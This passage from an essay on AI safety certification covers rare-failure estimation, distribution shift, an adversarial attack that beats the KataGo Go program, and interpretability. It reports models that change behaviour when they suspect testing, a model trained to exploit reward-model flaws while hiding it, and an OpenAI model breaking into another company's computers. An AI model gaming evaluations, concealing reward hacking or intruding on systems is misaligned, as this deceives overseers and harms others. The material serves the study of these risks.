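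$$\frac{50 \times 0.001}{500} = 0.0001$$

which is correct. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. That makes rates of around one in 10,000 affordable to measure, but one in a billion is still a long way off. Innocent changes of wording could also shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one question is a poor guide to the next.

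Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, handled the variation between questions by extrapolating from the worst ones. They measured the probability that a language model would respond harmfully to each question, for example by explaining how to make a dangerous chemical, then tracked how the highest probability grew as they added questions. In their statistical model, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

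Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 gets one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A company that had tested only 1,000 questions would therefore learn of the problem before its users found it.

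When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, 34% of forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and kept the mix of questions the same, while real use involves billions of questions. The method also assumes that the worst cases lie on a smooth curve with the ordinary ones, which would not be true of a backdoor that opens only for a secret key.

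The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants estimates that work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem. They fed random strings of text to tiny models with one to four layers and asked how often a particular word or fragment would become the model's top prediction. They measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model about four billion times. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

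One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then applies importance sampling. The other, activation extrapolation, works even if no sample produces the failure. This is like estimating the risk of a flood that takes both a high tide and a strong wind. Pairing every tide with every wind from 1,000 days of records gives a million combinations, some of them worse than any day on record. Wu and Hilton split the network's final activations into two parts and paired them in the same way, which turned 65,536 samples into about four billion.

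Both approaches did better than simple counting, and searching did best. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true rates in practice. They also found that the search methods often failed to find any of the rarest outputs and so estimated their rate as zero. The pairing method tended to overestimate because the two parts of the activations are not really independent, just as two diesel generators that share a fuel supply are not.

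Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. It finds activations that come somewhat close to producing the output, starts again from those to find closer ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the estimate is one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased than those of the pairing method, but it did worse when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. A safety case would probably be better served by the method that tends to overestimate.

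These experiments have so far used models far smaller than any commercial one, and the failure whose probability they estimate is a single word. A program can recognise a word without error and instructions for making a poison fairly well. Nobody has written a program that recognises the first steps towards a loss of control, so there is not yet a defined event whose probability these methods could estimate.

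## Inputs and conditions that testing did not cover

All these estimates apply only to the mix of inputs that the testers used. A system's operational profile is the range of inputs and conditions it meets in use, and how often each occurs. When real use differs from the tests or the training data, a problem called distribution shift, an estimate that was right for the tests can be badly wrong in practice.

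### Why a failure rate depends on the user

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the dependence as a sum. Let P(x) be the probability that the next request is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure on the next request is then

$$p = \sum_x F(x)\,P(x)$$

The system determines F and its users determine P, so two people can use the same program and see different failure rates. The number of faults in a program is also a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

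The charity's AI agent is a convenient example. Suppose it leaks donor records in one in a million ordinary conversations, but in one in 20 conversations where the user pretends to be a donor's lawyer. The charity's 10,000 tests include one fake lawyer. On that mix, the leak rate is

$$0.9999 \times 0.000001 + 0.0001 \times 0.05 \approx 0.000006$$

The tests have a 94% chance of finding nothing. If real use has the same mix, at 1,000 conversations a day, the charity can expect a leak every five and a half months. Then someone posts the lawyer trick online, and fake lawyers rise to 2% of conversations:

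$$0.98 \times 0.000001 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.001$$

The agent now leaks about once a day. Nobody has changed it, but its failure rate is about 170 times as high as before and more than three times the limit of 3 in 10,000 that the clean tests seemed to establish.

Many tests of AI models aren't designed to match real use. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults, which concentrate on difficult cases, from tests meant to estimate reliability, and compares the first to driving lessons and the second to a driving exam. Most hard benchmarks are closer to the lessons, so their failure rates could overstate the rate in ordinary use as easily as understate it. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) correct for this by estimating reliability on each type of task and weighting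 the results by how often a given user needs that type. A programmer and a lawyer therefore get different figures for the same model. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents whose memory or tools carry the effects of one task into the next.

### Seven inputs compared with any text at all

Engineers can write down a profile for some systems. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that give its position and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are too close in height, and the system's own previous advice. Each has a limited range. Dividing each of the six measurements into 20 steps and including the five possible pieces of previous advice gives 320 million combinations, which a computer can work through in an afternoon. This leaves gaps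 between the steps but no large region unexamined. Radar records of real traffic show roughly how often each kind of encounter happens.

By contrast, a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the sensible ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly notes that developers struggle to test all the realistic uses of general-purpose systems because people apply them in so many unanticipated contexts.

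AI companies have records of an enormous number of conversations, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues praise OpenAI's published data on how people use ChatGPT. Such records can support claims about average performance on past use. They are less useful for claims about rare failures because their categories are so broad that someone posing as a lawyer would probably be recorded as an ordinary customer asking a question.

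The inputs and conditions a system meets also change after release. An agent that gains access to email starts receiving text from strangers, some of whom write instructions for it. The agent's own actions also change its situation. If it deletes the wrong file, it has to continue in conditions its testers may never have set up. Job applicants who learn that a model reads their letters will start writing for the model.

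Adversarial users undermine the calculation more than any of these. The sum above treats P as unrelated to the system's faults. That is wrong for attackers, just as it was for the saboteurs whom the NRC left out of its safety goals. Once an attacker has found an input on which F is 1, he can send it as often as he likes, and can make it the most common input of the day even if ordinary users would trigger the fault only once in 5,000 years.

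### The attack on KataGo

Go offers an unusually clean experiment on this problem. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues trained a second program to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, without access to the network's parameters. It trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning.

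The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without searching future moves, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched version, which exploited a much deeper flaw. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

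The new attacker won 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 steps of search per move, which is enough to beat the best humans. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour.

The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it comfortably, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. But its method is a general plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves, so people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot on an online Go server. In the other game he captured the ring too, but the bot had enough points left to win. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Mezha.Media quotes him saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

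Russell told the Senate that an average human player could defeat such programs. That is an exaggeration, at least for Pelrine, whom the Financial Times placed one level below the top amateur ranking. Russell was right that the style of play is legal and would give a human opponent little trouble.

KataGo's developer gave a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later experiments. Rings of this kind are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has little data on them. They also vary a great deal, for example in size and in the state of the stones inside, and what the network learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Ordinary opponents almost never played in a way that would expose it.

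### How the defences fared

From December 2022, the developer started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one of the newer versions. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version running a deeper search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three more thorough defences. They trained new attackers against each one and let the defender use 65,536 steps of search per move.

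| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Much more training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | 42% |
| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All these three attackers used some version of the ring. A fourth, trained against a network that had itself been trained on rings, found an unrelated flaw in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

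The defences gave some protection. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the program that had been through nine rounds when that program searched 512 steps ahead, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks its makers already knew about, but an attacker doesn't have to reuse a known attack.

KataGo's rating is an average that depends on whom it plays. KataGo is superhuman against people who play normally, and Russell's suggestion that such performance may be "illusory" is too strong if he means otherwise. But a high average doesn't limit how bad the worst case can be, even in Go, where the possible moves are few and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. Despite this result, a safety claim could still hold for a system with no adversaries, but a claim for a system open to the public would need separate evidence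 about attacks.

### Models that notice they are being tested

Russell warned in Paris that a model may detect a test and behave differently. This is a special kind of distribution shift, in which test inputs differ from real ones in the feature that the model responds to. Volkswagen deliberately programmed cars to detect the official emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which repeating the official test would never have revealed.

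Language models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to Ifeng, a Chinese news site, the report says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

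A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found internal signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for doing little to estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

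A blogger's experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same statement made little difference to the previous version (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

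OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. That may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose.

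Test results would be a cautious estimate if models always behaved worse in tests than in real use. No one can assume this for the next model, or for a failure whose conditions have not yet occurred in real use. The rule of three does not correct for a bias of unknown size and direction.

### Four partial remedies

**Restricting use.** Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as certain streets in certain weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same for general AI models, and calls it unproductive to insist on first evaluating them for every conceivable task. Evidence gathered for one domain does not apply outside it, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes explicit for robots and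 other agents. Restricting use therefore depends on reliably detecting when the system is outside its domain. A car can compare its position with a map, but a chatbot that is supposed to answer only billing questions will still accept any text, and the filter that decides what counts as a billing question is usually another trained model.

**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** A detector can compare the network's internal activations on a new input with those on its training data, and pass the case to a person if the two differ too much. This assumes that dangerous inputs produce unfamiliar activations. Wang and colleagues found a few places in KataGo's network where activations differed sharply between a ring and an almost identical position without one, but by then they knew what to look for. The flaw with the two stones would be harder to catch because, as KataGo's developer points out, the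 same shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless. It becomes fatal only when the moves come in a particular order and a rule against repeating positions applies.

**Conformal prediction** gives a statistical guarantee for a black box without requiring engineers to understand it. For a network that names the object in a picture, engineers set aside 99 labelled pictures that it didn't train on. For each one, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means that the network was far off. They take the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new picture, the system lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold, perhaps "deer" and "dog".

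If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which puts the correct label on the list. In general, with *n* pictures and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

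and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For an error rate of one in a billion, *k* is larger than *n* unless the engineers have about a billion labelled pictures. With fewer, the system can keep its promise only by listing every label. Conformal prediction thus runs into much the same wall as ordinary testing.

The proof assumes that the old and new pictures come from the same mix, so it doesn't hold under distribution shift. Statisticians can correct for the shift by reweighting the scores, but only if they know how the mix has changed. The guarantee is also an average across all pictures. If 5% of the pictures come from night flights and the system is wrong on all of them, it can still be right 95% of the time. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that such methods describe uncertainty about single inputs, not the reliability of a system over a period of use.

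**Monitoring after release.** A developer can keep measuring the profile once people are using the system. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) adds new inputs of each type to the old counts, and notes that the estimate then changes slowly. Suppose the charity has counted 100 fake lawyers in a million conversations, then the trick spreads and 200 of the next 10,000 conversations involve one. The combined count puts fake lawyers at 0.03%, when the current figure is 2%. Pooling data from every copy of the system makes the estimate change faster. Dropping old data would too, but it would make the estimate noisier.

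Expanding deployment in stages, as Waymo did, limits the damage in the meantime. Suppose 100,000 conversations pass without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, so a next stage of a million conversations might bring 30 failures. That is tolerable if each is a leaked address. This works only if early failures are visible, small and reversible, and early users resemble later ones. Attackers may ignore a system until it has enough users to be worth attacking, and a model that behaves well only while it believes people are watching closely would pass the early stages despite being unsafe.

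### Whether larger models solve the problem

Defenders of the current approach can reply that this problem matters less as models grow, because larger models learn from more varied data, so fewer inputs are new to them and they handle new ones better. This reply has some merit. More search made KataGo harder to beat, and its developer's explanation implies that more varied experience would help further. KataGo is also an imperfect stand-in for a language model, because it learned almost everything from games against itself, while language models train on text by millions of people.

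Even so, the Go results are evidence against relying on size alone. KataGo was already far better than its human opponents when Pelrine beat related programs, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that raising average performance and adding simple defences may not be enough to make a system robust. A much larger or differently trained system might still be robust, but its developer would have to test for that separately and couldn't infer it from skill.

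People also use better models differently, which changes the models' operational profile. If a new model fails a tenth as often on unusual requests, but people trust it enough to give it 20 times as many, it will fail on them twice as many times as the old one did. A model that generalises well can also apply what it has learned about tests to tests it has never seen, so its results become harder to interpret as they improve.

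## The objection that people and institutions are never certified as safe

People also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions and behave better when an inspector is watching, and a surgeon's brain is no easier to read than a network's parameters. Yet patients let surgeons operate on them, passengers board planes, and populations live under governments with nuclear weapons. Several philosophers and computer scientists therefore see a double standard in requiring machines, but not people, to be certified as safe.

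### The black-box surgeon

In February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked on Twitter whether a cancer patient choosing between two surgeons would want one of them to be illegal. That one is an AI that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, and the other is a human who cures 80%. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes the post in full. Hinton had already made a similar point about everyday perception in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, using the example of a handwritten number, which both people and networks can recognise without being able to say how.

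*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people expect too much transparency from algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for a precedent to support it, in which case the written judgment doesn't describe how the judge decided. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think an AI system should give the kind of reasons people give, not an account of its inner calculations.

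Psychologists have found good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think that people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

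All this counts against demanding that AI explain itself, but Russell mainly demands evidence that disaster is unlikely. Hinton's example is more of a problem for him, because a cure rate is evidence of safety and can be measured without understanding the AI surgeon.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London developed the comparison with medicine in 2019. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) recounts his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood.

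London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. He accepts that engineers can justify a bridge's design by explaining it, because they know nearly all the relevant forces. He thinks testing is the better guide where such knowledge is missing. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because those models can be less accurate and miss diseases.

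London is right that a product can earn approval without anyone understanding how it works. Russell's own list of well-regulated products includes medicines, so he can hardly disagree. But regulators require controlled trials, which randomly assign patients with a particular disease to the new drug or to an alternative, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London wants similar rules for AI, with approval for specific tasks only, trials against existing care, and regular checks afterwards. Like Russell, London puts the burden of proof on the maker.

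One of London's examples shows why the specific task matters. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction was right for patients who got the usual treatment, but using it to decide who needed that treatment could have been deadly. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London would have kept the network for the predictions it got right and barred its use for deciding who needed treatment. His solution is reasonable, but it depends on someone noticing that the two uses differ.

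Drug trials also establish much weaker claims than the ones Russell wants. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Regulators can accept this because a bad drug harms patients one at a time and can be withdrawn. The pill sold in pharmacies is also the same as the one in the trial, and being tested can't change how it works.

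*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* replies to London that treatment is also a relationship between people, and that a black box leaves patients without answers to important questions. Muralidharan and Savulescu think decisions that someone can justify serve people better than transparent algorithms do, though they are discussing systems that keep a human in the loop. Both points concern what doctors owe their patients, and neither affects a patient's risk of dying from the treatment.

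### How regulators deal with human error

Regulators do certify people in the professions closest to Russell's examples. American airline pilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience, regular medical exams and repeated simulator tests. American reactor operators must pass written and practical exams to get a six-year licence, and they keep taking tests while they hold it.

Nuclear engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail at a particular task, so that they can include human error in the same fault trees as pump and valve failures. SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, starts from a failure probability of one in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and one in 1,000 for action (carrying out the response). *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that the action value reflects error rates for simple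 acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

The analyst then adjusts both values for eight conditions, including stress, training, written procedures and the time available. Suppose operators have to realise that a cooling pump has stopped and start another. Under normal conditions, the probability that they fail is

$$0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011$$

or about one in 90. If they have barely enough time to work out the problem, the diagnosis value rises tenfold and they fail about one time in ten. With time to spare it falls tenfold, and they fail one time in 500. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same influence twice, for example by penalising a task for being complex and again for taking longer because it is complex.

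SPAR-H also accounts for the way one error can make another more likely. If a crew has just missed one alarm, the analyst may put the chance of missing a closely related one at about 50%. Even under the best conditions, analysts don't usually assume a human failure rate below one in 100,000.

These figures are rough, and Whaley and colleagues say that uncertainty "pervades" the estimates of time. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) sets out the NRC's newer method. Even so, the figures show how little a reactor's safety depends on any one person. A plant can tolerate operators who fail one time in 90 because automatic shutdown, backup cooling and a containment building protect the public from their mistakes. An AI model would need equivalent barriers before the same failure rate could be tolerated.

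None of this reveals what a person is thinking. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, and he had hidden this from his employer.

The objection is strongest for governments, since nobody tests a president's reliability before giving them control of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose argument Peters summarises, replies to the double-standard objection by arguing that institutions make up for the limits of individuals through legal norms and social checks. Courts and elections do this for governments, with mixed success. But the fact that governments accepted the risk of nuclear catastrophe without proof of safety does not justify relaxing the rules for AI and letting companies add another risk of catastrophe.

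### How people differ from copies of a model

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh answered Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 with two arguments for a double standard. The first is that engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design but can't rewire a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does. In their example of the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers trying to prevent another crash needed to know that the software's design relied on a single sensor, not just that the software "believed" the nose was too high. The second argument is that a network may recognise dogs by a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, so any human-sounding reason for its answer would be inaccurate.

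The 737 MAX is an awkward example, because its software was ordinary code that engineers could read. The first argument supports demanding an explanation of the design where one is available at a reasonable cost, but no such explanation is available for a large network. The second argument supports Russell's position more strongly, because it suggests that such a network can't simply meet the human standard instead.

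Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but argues that this wouldn't settle whether both should meet the same standard. Human minds are opaque, but they evolved slowly, resemble one another and have a long record. AI systems change quickly and pursue whatever goals their makers give them. Hill writes that an opaque AI might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of fulfilling its instructions, which no human decision-maker would do.

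Hill calls human opacity "safe", which is too generous given that a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner. It is more accurate to say that the damage one person can do is limited. A pilot can crash one aircraft, and anyone planning something much larger usually needs helpers, who may refuse or reveal the plan, whereas an AI system that can start copies of itself may not need helpers.

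People's mistakes are also more independent than those of copies of an AI model. Suppose surgeons perform 10,000 operations a day and each independently makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 operations. About ten patients die each day, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose one AI model performs all the operations and has a fault that makes every operation fatal on one day in 1,000, when some condition triggers it everywhere at once. The average is still ten deaths a day, but 10,000 patients die on a single day. Surgeons' mistakes are not fully independent either. With radical mastectomy, surgeons all over the world made the same mistake for decades because they had learned the same theory. But they could not all adopt a new mistake overnight. Among copies of a model, a bad lesson could spread as fast as a good one. Hinton told the BBC that when one copy learns something, it is as if 10,000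 people instantly knew it, Fortune (2023) reported.

People can also lose their licence or go to prison, which gives them a reason to be careful. A model can't be punished in these ways, but its maker can pay damages, so the difference matters most when the harm exceeds what any company could pay. Peters adds that people who give a reason for a decision often then make themselves act in line with it, which makes them more predictable. He argues that the programs that explain an AI system's decisions have no such effect on the system. His argument fits the separate explanation programs of 2022 better than today's language models, whose earlier statements in a conversation influence what they write next. But a reason that a model gives in one conversation doesn't constrain what its copies do in other conversations.

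Exams work for pilots because the examiner knows at least as much about flying as the candidate. As models become more capable than the people who check them, examiners may no longer be able to tell good answers from merely persuasive ones.

### Replacing a person and adding a new danger

Three years after his tweet about the surgeon, Hinton said that companies shouldn't scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", according to Fortune (2023). The two statements are compatible, because an AI surgeon takes over a defined job from a person whose results hospitals can measure, while the risk of losing control of AI has no existing human performance to compare it with.

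For the surgeon, "better than the person it replaces" is a sensible test that needs relatively little data. A trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between Hinton's two cure rates. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers follows the same logic but needs far more data.

An average cure rate can still mislead. The AI researcher Kate Crawford asked in reply to Hinton what would happen if the AI surgeon had trained mostly on white men. Suppose it cures only 72% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, and 92% of everyone else. Its overall rate is still 90%, but that group would do better with a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients in every group. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* adds that "the human surgeon" is many different teams, some of which may do better than 90%. Hospitals might get the best results by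 sending each patient to whichever surgeon, human or AI, does best with that kind of tumour.

Within such limits the double-standard objection succeeds, and a law banning all medical AI that nobody can explain would cause deaths. Similarly, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. If one model replaced most of the world's surgeons, though, a good trial result would no longer be enough, because every copy could share the same fault.

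The objection is very weak for a new source of catastrophic risk, because there is no human baseline to beat. Defenders of the objection could propose the total risk of catastrophe as a baseline, including wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent. If AI halved a yearly risk of one in 1,000 and added a yearly risk of one in 10,000, people would be safer with it. This comparison is fair, but it requires evidence of how much risk AI would remove and how much it would add, and nobody has good evidence of either. Someone would also have to show that less dangerous systems couldn't provide the same protection.

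Hinton's patient accepts the risk for herself, while a company that risks losing control of its AI imposes the risk on everyone. People also tolerate surgeons and governments that have not been certified as safe partly because they can be removed, whereas an AI that people had lost control of, by definition, could not be.

Many AI systems need to pass both tests. A company that replaces programmers with an agent can fairly ask whether the agent makes fewer mistakes than they did. But an agent could write better code than all of them and still break into another company's computers, as an OpenAI model did at Hugging Face. Comparing bug counts would not have revealed that risk.

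## Whether interpretability research can supply the missing understanding

If developers could read a network's computations, they might discover before releasing a model that it tends to break into other computers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers are trying to make this possible. If they succeeded, the premise that nobody understands deep networks would be false, and AI companies could try to meet Russell's demand without giving up deep learning. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the research in 2023, writing that the lack of understanding makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe".

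### Features and superposition

Single neurons, the units that make up each layer, are the obvious place to start, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known example, in an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand.

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept, or feature, then corresponds to a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs three features. It could use these patterns:

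$$\text{cat} = (1,\ 0) \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad \text{boat} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To read how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies the neurons' outputs by the matching entries of the feature's pattern, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. For a picture of a cat, the neurons output (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for cat and 0 for the other two features. For a picture with both a cat and a car, the patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and car readings both fall to 0.5. The scheme therefore works well if the features rarely occur together. But the first neuron reacts to all three features.

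A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the features. Researchers train it to rebuild a layer's activations *x* (the numbers that its neurons output) from a long list of patterns *d*ᵢ, each used with a strength *f*ᵢ of zero or more. Training minimises

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, a good autoencoder would end up with the cat, car and boat patterns. Researchers then label each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

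### One answer traced through Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related tool to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The tool has 30 million features and learns to imitate what the model's neurons compute. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the neurons with these features to build a "replacement model" that roughly reproduced the original. On each prompt, they added error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the remaining difference. They left the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, unchanged.

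They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, dropped the minor contributions, and grouped features with related meanings. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". A weaker path leads directly from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route.

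Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, since swapping states would have had little effect on a model that relied only on the shortcut.

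The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A safety case could use a graph produced by the method to explain one answer, but not to support a claim about the next prompt, which would need its own graph. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input persists for all inputs within a small distance of it. The proof doesn't extend to the unfamiliar requests that a safety claim also has to cover.

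Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to avoid revealing this. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. One of the flaws was a preference for poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the model's chance of starting such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The model's habit of recommending chocolate in recipes came mostly from other pathways, so an auditor who found only the features representing the flaws would have missed the main cause of that habit.

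### Whether neurons are readable after all

Nick Cammarata, who helped popularise the cat-and-car neuron, now thinks he misread it. He says it was responding to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have functions people can understand, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples.

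Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the old image network with ordinary improvements to its design. This made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some strange combinations can be explained simply by how the neuron developed. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He calls all this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

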